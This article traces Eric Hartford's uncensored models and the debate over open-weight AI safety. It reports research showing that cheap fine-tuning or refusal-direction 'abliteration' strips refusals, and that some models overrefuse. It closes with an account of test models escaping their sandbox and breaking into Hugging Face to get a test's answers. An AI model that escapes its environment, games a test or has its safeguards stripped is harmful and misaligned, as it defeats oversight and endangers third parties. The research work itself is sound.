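# Eric Hartford's uncensored models and the dispute over open-weight AI safety, 2023 to 2026

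## Hartford's first models and his case for them, 2023

Since the spring of 2023, the software engineer Eric Hartford has published language models that seldom refuse a request, which he calls uncensored models. The best known are WizardLM-Uncensored and the Dolphin series. Both sides cite them in the dispute over whether AI developers should release models that anyone can download and change.

A language model is the part of a chatbot that produces the text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, set during training on a large body of writing. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's weights on its own servers and lets customers send in questions. Anyone can download a model with open weights, run it privately and alter it. Its developers cannot monitor what people ask it, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

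Developers build a chatbot in stages. They start with a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained to answer questions. Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a smaller set of examples, turns it into a model that follows instructions. Some of this later training is safety training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A reply that declines a request is called a refusal. Hartford uses "alignment" loosely for all the values and limits a model learns in training, including refusals.

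By his own account, Hartford came to machine learning after 25 years as a software engineer, some of them at Microsoft, as 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI* notes. On 20 March 2023 he revived a neglected blog to announce that he was "digging into Machine Learning", and showed a small program he had written while following a video lecture, which produced poor imitations of Shakespeare. Nine days later he asked which was the most powerful AI he could customise on his new graphics card. His answer was a mid-sized version of LLaMA, a family of models that Meta had released for non-commercial use.

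A user named Delcos (2023) had posted thanks for the smallest WizardLM-Uncensored model by 8 May, in *You're doing gods work son*, so the model was public by then. The group that Hartford founded took the name Cognitive Computations and later became Quixi AI. Its core values include "The Right to Keep and Bear Computations", a play on the American constitutional right to bear arms.

### Where the refusals came from

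On 15 May, eight weeks after the Shakespeare program, Hartford published *Uncensored Models*, an essay explaining what he had done and why. He began with the question of why open chat models such as Alpaca, Vicuna and WizardLM refused requests much as ChatGPT did, sometimes in nearly the same words. Small teams and hobbyists had built these models that spring without anything like OpenAI's safety staff.

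Hartford's explanation is that the models had learned to refuse from ChatGPT. To turn a base model into a chatbot, a team needs many thousands of example questions with good answers, and the cheap way to get the answers was to ask ChatGPT and save its responses. Some of those responses were refusals, so a model trained on the collection learned when to refuse and how to phrase it, "like a big brother teaching little brother".

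Hartford quotes one such example from WizardLM's training data. The prompt is a spy-themed word puzzle in which the message "meet me tonight" must be hidden in the last letters of a list of quotations about success. The response in the data is a refusal, which gives the reason that an AI assistant cannot help with illegal activities such as espionage. A model trained on this example learns to refuse harmless word puzzles.

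Broadly, his remedy was to remove the refusals from the training examples and train the base model again on the rest. WizardLM-Uncensored is therefore a second model, trained from the same base on data with most of the refusals removed, rather than the original model altered to stop refusing.

Hartford also removed answers that he considered biased. He wrote that ChatGPT follows American popular culture and law and has a liberal and progressive slant, for which he linked to a Brookings article and some press reports. The notes published with the 13-billion-parameter version, Quixi AI's *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored*, describe the discarded answers as containing "alignment / moralizing". Hartford decided what counted as moralising, so while the result has fewer of OpenAI's values in it, the choice of what to drop reflects his own.

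### The case for uncensored models

Hartford began his essay by conceding that, for general purposes, OpenAI's alignment is "actually pretty good". He thought it "unarguably a good thing" for a popular chatbot on a public website to resist questions about making bombs or methamphetamine, and he recognized that refusals protect the company legally and politically. But he objected to the same limits in a model that people download and run themselves.

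That position is narrower than the word "uncensored" suggests, but it relies on whoever runs the model to put some limits back. Anyone who downloads the model can put it behind a public website, and if they add no limits, strangers will use a chatbot without the ones Hartford thinks a public chatbot should have.

Two days later Hartford published *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, in which he asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, to explain why his essay was wrong and then to argue the other way. He wrote that he turned to a model because his human opponents tended towards "shrill demagoguery". He allowed that both sides had some validity but called his own argument "stronger and, of course, correct". That verdict carries no weight, because he commissioned the debate and judged it himself, and GPT-4 would have argued either side on request. Still, GPT-4 raised some good objections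 to particular arguments in the essay.

His first argument was about culture. "Democrats deserve their model. Republicans deserve their model," he wrote, and he said the same of Christians, Muslims and every other interest group. He argued that there is no one correct alignment, and saw no reason for it to be OpenAI's if there were.

Hartford's argument is hard to rebut on questions where these groups disagree. It is hard to justify letting one company in San Francisco decide how a chatbot talks about abortion or religion in every country. But his filter targeted every refusal, so it also removed limits that Democrats and Republicans share, such as refusing to help someone poison a neighbour.

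The rebuttal is that the interest group could be a hate group, or an extremist faction that wants help spreading its message. The counter-rebuttal is that this is a job for the police, and that limiting the tool would suppress speech. That view is possible, but it means accepting that "every demographic and interest group" has no exceptions, and Hartford did not write any in.

Hartford also argued that refusals block legitimate uses. His examples were writing a novel whose villains rape and murder (he mentioned *Game of Thrones*), a consenting adult's erotic roleplay with software, and plain curiosity. He wrote that wanting to know how a bomb works is "completely different from actually building and using one" and that the knowledge is not illegal.

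The essay's best point is about fiction, and later measurements of overrefusal, the refusal of harmless requests, give some indication of how common the problem is. A villain can be frightening without a recipe that works, so a model could in principle serve the novelist fully and still withhold the recipe. The early open models made this distinction badly, as the spy puzzle shows, but that is as much a reason to improve it as to remove it.

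The argument from curiosity is harder to assess. Most people who ask how a bomb works are only curious, but the few who intend harm ask in the same words, so whoever publishes the weights is choosing one policy for both groups.

Then there is ownership, the argument that people quote:

> It's *my* computer, it should do what I want.

Hartford argues that an AI on his own machine should not get to decide whether to answer him, just as his toaster toasts when he wants, his car drives where he wants and his knife cuts what he wants. He wants an answer and does "not want it arguing with me".

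Hartford's argument is persuasive as a complaint about control. A refusal in a downloaded model is the result of a decision a company made earlier about a user it has never met, and the user cannot appeal it. When a request affects only the user, it is not obvious why the company should decide.

The comparison with household objects works less well once other people can get hurt. A toaster can do little harm outside the kitchen. GPT-4 made roughly this objection in its rebuttal: an AI system, unlike a toaster, can have effects across a society, so somebody has to be accountable for it. A knife is a closer match because it can injure a third party, but it does not explain to an unskilled person where to cut, or answer follow-up questions. The comparison with a knife assumes that a model adds very little to what a determined person could find anyway, and that assumption has to be tested by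 measurement.

Hartford replies at the end of the essay that users are responsible for whatever they do with the output, just as they would be with a knife, a car or a lighter. The notes to Quixi AI's 13-billion-parameter model add a gun to the list, call the items dangerous objects, and warn that publishing what the model generates "is the same as publishing it yourself".

Holding users responsible is a sensible and fairly conventional rule about blame. It protects people only if someone can find the user afterwards, which is harder when the model runs on a private machine and keeps no record that anyone else can see. Hartford's own examples also involve more than user responsibility, since drivers need licences, cars must pass safety rules, and many countries restrict who may own a gun. The counter-rebuttal that GPT-4 wrote on Hartford's side even uses the rules of the road as its model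 of good policy. The car comparison therefore supports letting people have the models and regulating them.

### Composable alignment and the first Dolphin

The essay's last argument, which Hartford called composable alignment, would address the problem he had conceded. He argued that values should be a separate layer, added by whoever deploys the model. They would have to start with a model that follows instructions and has no limits of its own, he wrote, because otherwise there is "nothing to build alignment on top of".

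Later in 2023, Hartford explained his position more fully to 404 Media. "I do not oppose alignment," he said. He wanted it "in the hands of the service providers, not baked into the instruction model", so that Catholic community services, Planned Parenthood, Disney and the restaurant chain Chick-fil-A could each have their own AI.

Hartford seems to have thought from the start that limits belong in the service around a model. On 30 March, before any of his uncensored models existed, he listed the components of an open ChatGPT clone, including a content moderation system to catch replies that were "undesired, unethical, or illegal".

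The scheme has clear advantages for an honest service provider, which knows its users and can set limits to suit them without first undoing whatever limits the model inherited from OpenAI. The provider probably doesn't have to start from an unlimited model, since it can also retrain one that already refuses requests, but starting without limits is probably easier.

The weakness of composable alignment is that the alignment layer is optional. Disney will add one, but a person who wants help with a crime will leave it off, and nobody can require it under this design. The approach therefore protects the customers of careful companies but does very little for third parties, who were also the problem with the knife comparison. Hartford released WizardLM-Uncensored without a layer. According to its notes, the model "has no guardrails", and anyone who wants them has to add them.

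On 28 May, thirteen days after the essay, Hartford released a model with limits. Samantha is a companion chatbot modelled on the one in the film *Her* and trained to present itself as sentient. Hartford spent six days and about 1,000 dollars collecting some 6,000 conversations from GPT-4 to train it. Samantha offers friendship and advice but refuses to help with anything illegal or take part in romance or sexual roleplay. Hartford asked people not to request an uncensored version, calling Samantha his daughter.

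This fits his view that makers should be free to choose. It fits composable alignment less well, because he taught Samantha its limits through its training conversations. These limits are built into the model in the same way he had complained about, so anyone who downloads Samantha gets Hartford's choices too.

Dolphin was the larger project. Microsoft researchers had described a model called Orca, which learned from GPT-4's step-by-step explanations as well as its answers. In *Dolphin*, Hartford reasoned that Microsoft might never release the training data, so he and a group of volunteers set out to reproduce it. They assembled about 4.5 million examples, roughly a million with answers from GPT-4 and the rest from the older GPT-3.5. They filtered out refusals, evasions and bias, as he had for WizardLM, so that users could add their own "personalized alignment". He released the data under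 a licence that allows commercial use, and he planned to train Dolphin on several base models.

### Reception

In July 2023, The New York Times ran an article that presented uncensored chatbots as a quarrel over free speech and quoted Hartford's lines about ownership and control. In August, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced grants for open-source AI developers, including Hartford. *Supporting the Open Source AI Community* (Bornstein and Radovanovic, 2023) listed "removing censorship from LLM outputs" among the kinds of project that make models more useful, alongside security research and getting models to run on cheap machines.

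The firm stressed that the money was a grant, not an investment, and did not disclose the amount. Hartford told 404 Media that the grant paid for Dolphin's computing and that the firm had no control over the project. The one condition was that the firm could choose whether he thanked it by name when the model came out. He also mentioned a planned dinner where recipients might come up with ideas for start-ups. The grant is better evidence that a large investor wanted Dolphin to exist than that the investor influenced how Hartford built it.

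404 Media, a technology news site, covered the grant critically and tested the models, which few commentators on either side had done. Its reporter put three questions to ChatGPT and a small version of Dolphin, and two of them to WizardLM-Uncensored. ChatGPT declined to answer a question about suicide methods. Dolphin gave a warning and a suicide hotline number, then answered when the reporter insisted. Another question asked for a plan to round up American Jews. ChatGPT declined again, while Dolphin explained what was wrong with the question and then partly complied under pressure. WizardLM-Uncensored produced a plan directed at undocumented immigrants.

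The reporter's third question was why some races have lower IQs than others. ChatGPT refused to discuss it. WizardLM-Uncensored called the subject controversial and suggested that there was some evidence for the claim. Dolphin rejected the premise, answering that there is no valid evidence for claims linking race and intelligence.

One journalist put a few questions to two small models, so the results cannot show how often either model behaves this way. They do show that models called "uncensored" can behave quite differently. Hartford had filtered the training data for both, yet Dolphin at first responded with something like a moral objection and complied only after the reporter pressed. The objection presumably came from the millions of ordinary answers from OpenAI's models in its training data, which carry attitudes that a filter for refusals does not catch.

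The replies to the IQ question support both sides of the dispute. Dolphin's reply was more useful than ChatGPT's failure to answer, because someone who asks the question in earnest is better off hearing that its premise is false. Hartford had been arguing something close to this. WizardLM-Uncensored's reply supports another point in GPT-4's rebuttal, that a model may comply and still be wrong.

Hartford's argument is weaker on the suicide question. He told 404 Media that "the information is already in the base model", and that he was only separating the alignment from the instruction training. But instruction training is what lets a person in distress ask a plain question and get a plain answer. Holding the user responsible also doesn't help much when the user is the one in danger.

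Abeba Birhane, who studies racist and sexist bias in AI training data at the Mozilla Foundation and Trinity College Dublin, told 404 Media that open datasets are bad too, but that researchers can at least inspect them. They mostly have to guess what is in OpenAI's data, and what she could gather suggested that it was "likely to be worse".

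## What safety researchers found, and what each side drew from it, 2023 to 2024

Hartford's first models showed little about whether a company's safety training could withstand tampering, because the refusals he filtered out came from ChatGPT. Meta made a harder test possible in July 2023 when it released Llama 2, a family of models with up to 70 billion parameters. The public could download both the base models and Llama 2-Chat, a version Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests.

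*Llama 2* (2023) describes that training. People wrote hostile requests, along with safe replies for the model to imitate. Meta then trained a second model to score replies for safety and used the scores to steer the chat model. Finally, Meta had the chat model answer under an instruction to be safe and responsible, and trained it to give the same answers without the instruction. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) says Meta hired more than 350 people for the first stage alone. If outsiders could cheaply undo all this, the problem would lie in releasing weights at all, and Hartford would be only one of many people able to exploit it.

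### Undoing Llama 2's safety training

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that they had undone the safety training of three sizes of Llama 2-Chat with one graphics processor and less than $200. They gave 783 harmful requests to both Meta's version of the largest model and their own. Meta's version refused 744 of them, or 95%, and theirs refused 5. Their version also scored slightly higher than Meta's on two standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

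*BadLlama* reports the same kind of result for the 13-billion-parameter model, again for under 200 dollars, and compares the altered model with a WizardLM-Uncensored model built on Llama 2. Given 520 harmful instructions, Llama 2-Chat refused 99%, WizardLM-Uncensored 13% and BadLlama 2%. These figures are rough, because the researchers only searched the replies for stock refusal phrases, and 24 of the instructions were variations on how to build a bomb. But human judges who read replies to a broader set of questions ranked the three models in the same order. A small team with 200 dollars could therefore produce a model that refused less than WizardLM-Uncensored did. Neither group of researchers released its altered models or its training data.

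Meta reported that training the whole Llama 2 family took about 3.3 million hours of processor time, which Gade and colleagues priced at roughly 5 million dollars. The 13-billion-parameter model alone, which is the fairer comparison, cost about 553,000 dollars to train, more than 2,700 times the 200 dollars it took to undo its safety training. The estimate covers only computing, not the wages of the people who wrote the safety examples.

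Fine-tuning can also weaken safety training unintentionally. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a small Llama 2-Chat model on ordinary, harmless instructions and answers, much as a business might when adapting a model to its own work. They had GPT-4 grade the model's replies to 330 harmful requests. The share given the worst grade rose from 0.3% before fine-tuning to 16.1% after. They give the hypothetical example of a company that fine-tunes a model to build a chatbot for high school students, relies on the original safety training, and doesn't notice that the fine-tuning has damaged it.

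The same team got a similar result from GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights OpenAI keeps private but which customers could pay to fine-tune. The share rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Keeping weights private evidently doesn't guarantee safety, which helps the case for open models. But OpenAI can screen customers' training examples or withdraw the service, and Qi and colleagues told it about their results before publishing. Meta can't take either step with a copy of its model on someone else's computer.

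The researchers also tried to repair the damage, and their results bear on Hartford's composable alignment, which leaves the limits to whoever deploys a model. When they mixed refusal examples into the harmless training data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% to between 20% and 22%, still far above the original 5.5%. They tried only a simple remedy, and a careful provider might do better, but safeguards added later may not work as well as the safety training they replace.

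### The refusal direction

By the end of 2023, it was clear that safety training was easy to remove, but much less clear why. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) offered an explanation. A model's internal activity as it processes a request consists of long lists of numbers. In each of 13 open chat models from five families, the researchers found one pattern in these numbers, now called the refusal direction, that largely determined whether the model refused.

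When researchers suppressed this pattern, called the refusal direction, models answered harmful requests that they had almost always refused before. Adding the pattern made models refuse harmless requests. Google's Gemma, for example, declined to give the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. Altering a model's weights to suppress its refusal direction is commonly called abliteration.

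The altered models kept nearly all of their other abilities. Their scores for general knowledge, science questions and arithmetic barely changed, though scores on a test of truthfulness fell by 1 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. The test includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects models tend to refuse. The method did not always work. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, none of the six altered models the researchers tested complied with more than about 85%.

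These results suggest that refusal training is a thin layer over knowledge that stays intact. If safety training had erased what a model knew about making a weapon, suppressing one pattern could not have brought the knowledge back. Later work complicates the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each, with refusals on safety grounds lying closer to one another than to replies such as "I am not able to do that". *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that one pattern marks a request as harmful and a separate one produces the refusal. A model can thus answer a request that its internal activity still marks as harmful, which, if anything, supports the idea of a thin layer.

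Safety researchers also used Hartford's models. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) tested jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's refusals, on Dolphin because it would answer without them. Any drop in the quality of its answers therefore had to come from the jailbreak making the model less capable. The jailbreaks that worked best on other models tended to cause such a drop.

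### Two conclusions from one finding

David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, made the critics' case in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI* in December 2023. Harris (2023) argued that a developer who publishes weights can no longer correct mistakes. The developer cannot see who is misusing the model or cut them off, and cannot recall the copies if a dangerous ability comes to light. He called release "an irreversible imposition of risk upon society". Anyone can strip the safeguards, so a developer should judge a model before release as if it had none.

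Lermen and colleagues held a milder version of the same view. They urged developers to evaluate the effects of fine-tuning before releasing a model, but accepted that the models of the day posed a limited risk of misuse. Harris wanted to pause new open releases until removing a model's safeguards took about as much effort or money as training a similar model from scratch. By the figures in *BadLlama*, Llama 2 missed that standard by a factor of thousands. No developer then knew how to meet it, so the pause would have been a ban in practice for any model it covered. Harris wanted to exempt models that posed no threat, but he suggested treating a model as higher-risk if it had more than 10 billion parameters or cost more than $100,000 to train. The middle-sized Llama 2 met both criteria.

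Defenders of open models started from the same evidence. Hartford had already told 404 Media that the information was in the base model, and the Llama 2 results supported his claim. A ban on WizardLM-Uncensored would remove one copy of a model that a competent stranger could recreate for less than $200. Harris himself gave an example of how little a takedown can achieve: GPT-4chan, a model trained by its creator to imitate hateful posts on the message board 4chan. The hosting site Hugging Face removed it after more than 1,500 downloads, and people could still get it elsewhere.

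The two conclusions are compatible. If an uncensored version adds nothing that was not in the base model, then publishing the base model was the decision that mattered, as Harris argued. And if some future base model contained a workable route to a biological weapon, Hartford's argument would be a reason to withhold it, because nothing anyone did afterwards would help. A defender cannot consistently call a ban on uncensored versions futile and also cite the developer's safety training as proof that the original was safe to release. They can still argue that no open model yet contains anything dangerous enough to withhold, but that factual claim needs evidence.

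The futility argument also leaves out convenience. One of Harris's undergraduates installed Llama 2 Uncensored on a laptop in 15 minutes and got "compelling, if not fully coherent" answers about building a bomb. The student probably would not have spent a week and 200 dollars altering Llama 2 to get such answers. Removing ready-made versions from the big hosting sites might deter impulsive or curious people, though it would do little to stop a determined group with some technical skill.

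### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) centres on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools and sources already make possible. By this measure, whether a model without safeguards is dangerous depends on what people could do without it. The paper's 25 authors came from universities, civil society groups, and organisations with a stake in open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

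"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" proposes analysing one kind of misuse at a time. An analyst identifies the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, then examines the evidence that open models add to the risk and how easily society could defend itself against that added risk. The analyst also states the assumptions behind the analysis. The paper applies this framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and judges six incomplete, which does not mean that those studies were wrong about the danger.

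The researchers compared automated searches for software flaws with sexual images made of real people without their consent. Attackers have long had tools for finding flaws, and defenders can run the same tools on their own software, usually with better access to it. As of February 2024, the researchers knew of no case in which a malicious user had successfully automated the search with an open model, and they rated the marginal risk from such searches as low.

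People had used Photoshop to make sexualised images of others for years before open image models appeared, and one bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 such images of women. But open models made it much easier for an unskilled person to target someone in particular, and many of them ran on a phone or laptop. The paper cited real victims and rated the marginal risk as considerable. Because nobody could recall the general-purpose models, it recommended acting against versions tailored for this abuse and against the spread of the images. This partly answers the futility argument, because in this case taking down altered models was worth doing even though the originals stayed in circulation.

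The conclusion about software dates from early 2024 and rested on the assumption that defenders would keep their advantage as models improved, so it does not automatically apply to the models of 2026. The same caution applies to the two studies that were then the best available evidence for Hartford's comparison of a model with a knife. In those studies, cited by Kapoor and colleagues, language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack.

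Using marginal risk to guide policy has a weakness that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares to boiling a frog. If each new model adds only a little to the risk from those already available, every release looks acceptable while the total risk keeps growing. The report recommends first deciding how much total risk is tolerable. This weakness is quite relevant to uncensored models, because each one adds very little risk once its base model is public.

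### The NTIA report and SB 1047

After President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the US government put the question to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. The order covered powerful "dual-use" models, which it defined as those with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose serious risks to security or public health. The size requirement left out the smallest Llama 2. A model counted as dual-use even if it came with safeguards against dangerous uses, so the government had already adopted the critics' rule of judging a model as if its safeguards were absent.

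NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* appeared in July 2024, after the agency received 332 public comments. NTIA acknowledged that people can remove an open model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, then share the modified model, but concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to watch for rising risks, partly by tracking how long open models take to match the abilities of the leading closed ones, and to be ready to act.

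That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in mid-2024, but released weights cannot be recalled. NTIA itself warned that proof of a danger might arrive only after someone had developed or released a model that posed it. Waiting is defensible because open models lag behind closed ones, so a dangerous ability should appear first in a model whose owner can still restrict it, though a shorter lag leaves less warning.

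California came closer to legislating with Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive models assess and reduce the risk of catastrophic harm. It applied only to models that cost more than 100 million dollars in computing power to train, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, so neither Llama 2 nor anything Hartford had built on it came near the threshold. Developers would have needed to be able to shut down a covered model, but only the copies they controlled. However, the final text treated a cheaply fine-tuned copy of a covered model as a derivative of the original, and the original developer was expected to take reasonable care that such derivatives did not enable a catastrophe.

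Opponents of SB-1047 feared that the bill would affect hobbyists indirectly. Howard (2024) argued against it in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, and Mozilla (2024) warned of serious harm to open-source development. An *Open Letter* asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill listed 228 signatories, including the founder of Nous Research, another developer of open models, but not Hartford. Siddhartha Jain, an Nvidia researcher who signed, wrote that hobbyists depend on models from large companies, and that the bill would make it "far too risky" for those companies to publish weights. Another signatory used Hartford's comparison with cars, arguing that nobody blames the manufacturer when a criminal drives one.

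Jain's point was the stronger one, because a company that is held responsible for what strangers do to its model, and can't stop them, may well decide not to publish it. Harris would have considered that a success for the law, at least if the model was dangerous. The legislature passed the bill on 29 August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it a month later, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. Meeting that objection would mean regulating cheaper models too, which the signatories had not asked for.

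## Who should set a model's limits: the user-aligned and lab-aligned positions, 2024 to 2026

Some makers of uncensored models had begun to describe them differently before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In 2023 Hartford had mostly treated "alignment" as something to remove from a model and leave to whoever deployed it. From 2024 these makers argued that their models were aligned too, but to the person using them.

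### From refusals to "user-aligned"

Nous Research took the user-aligned position in 2024 with Hermes 3, a family of models fine-tuned from Meta's Llama 3.1. It complained that closed models refuse simple questions and "hallucinate an authority's form of morality". It called Hermes 3 "unlocked, uncensored and highly steerable", and described its wider aim as "individual-alignment", meaning a model that adapts to each person's needs and wants. Nous therefore trained Hermes 3 to follow instructions exactly, including the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot's operator writes in advance.

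Nous's complaint is broader than Hartford's irritation with a computer that argued with him. A model could answer every question and still fail Nous's standard if it lectured or flattered people in ways they couldn't change.

Hartford's group, Cognitive Computations, made a similar case between the two Hermes releases, in the notes to its small model *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*. The group complained that the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini control the system prompt, change or withdraw versions that a business relies on, impose the same alignment on every application, and can see every query. With Dolphin, the group wrote, "You decide the alignment."

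Three of these complaints have little to do with refusals. A business that downloads Meta's Llama 3.1, with its safety training intact, can keep one version for as long as it likes, write its own system prompt and keep its queries private. It would need something like Dolphin only if it objects to one-size-fits-all alignment and needs a model to do things that Meta trained Llama to refuse.

In its August 2025 announcement of Hermes 4, Nous Research referred to "our legacy of user-aligned models". The notes to the smallest version, *Hermes-4-14B*, describe it as "aligned to you". "Lab-aligned" is a descriptive label for the contrasting case, in which the company that trained a model sets its limits, and is not Hartford's term.

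Nous also called Hermes 4 "neutrally aligned", but a neutral model should favor no position, whereas a user-aligned one should favor whatever its user wants. Neutrality is probably unattainable, because training determines how a model behaves when nobody has given it instructions. Cognitive Computations warned that Dolphin without a system prompt "will act in a default way that might not be what you want". When Nous left the system prompt blank and asked the largest version of Hermes 3 who it was, the model answered in the character of a frightened amnesiac, a default that Nous had not expected and no user had chosen.

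### The lab, the operator and the user

The term "user-aligned" makes most sense when one person runs a model on their own computer, because that person both writes the system prompt and asks the questions. But many people use a chatbot that a business has built on someone else's model. Three parties then influence how the model behaves: the lab that trained it, the business (or "operator") that writes the system prompt, and the end user.

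Dolphin's makers promise control to "the system owner", which in a business setting means the operator. In their own example, the system prompt tells Dolphin to write code only in the programming language Go, even if the user asks for another language. The user then asks for Python and, if Dolphin works as intended, doesn't get it. This behavior is operator-aligned, though it may suit a company that works only in Go.

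The stakes can be higher than the choice of a programming language. Suppose a company runs a companion chatbot and earns more the longer its customers talk. Its system prompt tells the character to sound hurt whenever a customer mentions seeing other people. A lonely customer writes that her sister has invited her for the weekend, and asks whether she should go. She wants honest advice, but a model that obeys the system owner will make her feel guilty about leaving. She can't change the system prompt and probably can't see it. If the chatbot runs on Dolphin, Dolphin's makers have left it to the company to decide whether the model should treat her this way.

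OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, has a rule for this situation. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company added a section in October 2025 that discourages language likely to isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on a chatbot. The section has "root" authority, so operators cannot override it. Here the lab's limit protects the user from the operator, which is easy to miss when considering only labs and users.

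### The labs' answer

OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, with root rules first, then system, developer and user instructions, and finally guidelines on matters such as style. "Developer" here means the operator. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants a small set of hard rules and a larger set of defaults that people can change. A user who asks for an insulting roast should normally get one despite a default against abuse, but the model should refuse to help make a bomb whatever the operator has written. Someone who wants a business plan for a tobacco company should get it without having to justify the business.

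OpenAI keeps the hard rules few for a reason close to Hartford's complaint. It wrote that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The company revised the document on 29 October 2026, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces its summary. The guidance now follows five values, including faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization and human agency.

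Anthropic published its own rules for its general-access models in January 2026, in *Claude's Constitution*. *Claude's new constitution*, also from Anthropic, names three parties: Anthropic, operators and end users. Operators can adjust Claude's behaviour within the company's limits. The Decoder quotes a passage that Hartford might agree with, against "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability". Yuval Shany, in University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, noted that Anthropic's own interests generally take precedence over those of operators and users, but he credited the company with admitting this openly.

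In their written policies, the labs already accept much of the user-aligned case, though OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the Model Spec describes. The remaining dispute is over the short list of things that no customer can change. OpenAI invites public comment on that list but makes the final decision, and a customer who disagrees cannot take the model elsewhere.

Many of the fixed rules concern people outside the conversation, whom the term "user-aligned" leaves out. Alignment theory helps explain the omission. In 2018 the researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. By this definition, a model that does its best to help a poisoner is aligned with the poisoner. The definition covers only a technical problem and leaves open who should get help with what, which the makers of user-aligned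 models also need to decide.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that, because people disagree about morality, the task is to find principles for AI that people with different values could accept as fair. A rule against helping poisoners would easily pass that test, but a rule about how a chatbot should discuss abortion might not. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a model can serve people with different values in several ways, such as by presenting the range of reasonable answers or letting users steer it towards particular values. Hermes is an attempt at steering. A model can be very steerable on politics, religion and taste and still refuse to help with a murder.

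### What the refusal tests measure

How much the labs' limits hinder ordinary users depends partly on how often models refuse without good reason. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes RefusalBench, a test Nous built to measure refusals. Nous identified 32 kinds of request that leading models typically refuse, wrote 166 prompts to cover them, and used Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, to judge which replies were refusals. Higher scores broadly mean fewer refusals.

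The largest Hermes 4 scored 57.1 when it reasoned before answering and 43.2 when it didn't. Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size scored 21.7, so Nous's training made a large difference. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, came close to Hermes with 51.3, while GPT-5 scored 11.3. Two open-weight models from OpenAI scored lowest, at 5.6 and 4.8, and as released they refused more than any closed model on the list.

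Nous reversed the scoring for requests about harm to minors, human trafficking and exploitation, and suicide or self-harm, so that a refusal earns points. Few people would object to these exceptions, but Nous chose them on behalf of every user, which is what it criticises other labs for doing. They are also hard to reconcile with a claim of neutrality, and they suggest that Nous's real disagreement with OpenAI is about where the limits should lie.

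RefusalBench counts refusals but does not measure overrefusal. Nous picked its topics because leading models refuse them, and did not establish that the requests are harmless. GPT-5's low score could therefore mean that it is far too cautious or that many of the prompts deserve a refusal. The test also does not support Nous's claim that Hermes 4 leads other models in "conforming to your values", because a refusal count does not measure whether a reply fits a particular user's values.

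In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues built XSTest, a test of overrefusal with 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. Llama 2-Chat flatly refused more than a third of them. That is a serious failure, and it supports Hartford's complaint that year. The result is poor evidence about the models of 2026, because developers have worked on the problem since. In September 2025, for instance, OpenAI rewrote its guidance on refusals to favour what it calls safe completion, which it expected to make replies near the safety limits more helpful.

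### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Less than a year later, safeguards hindered a legitimate user during an emergency. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the systems of the hosting company Hugging Face and stole several credentials. Staff wanted AI to help them work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. The company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it first tried leading commercial models, but the log was full of real attack commands and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

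Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on their own machines. It helped them do in hours what would usually take days, and the stolen credentials recorded in the log never left the company.

Five days after that disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible for the intrusion. It had been testing the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, with their refusals reduced and without the filters it uses for the public. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

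Advocates of looser limits had already used the story to support their case. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, wrote that "The guardrails actually impaired defensive security" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). After OpenAI's role emerged, the AI researcher Andrew Ng similarly called the incident a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier, though he accepted that models should refuse some requests, such as detailed directions for hurting someone (Ng, 2026, *When Guardrails Go Wrong*).

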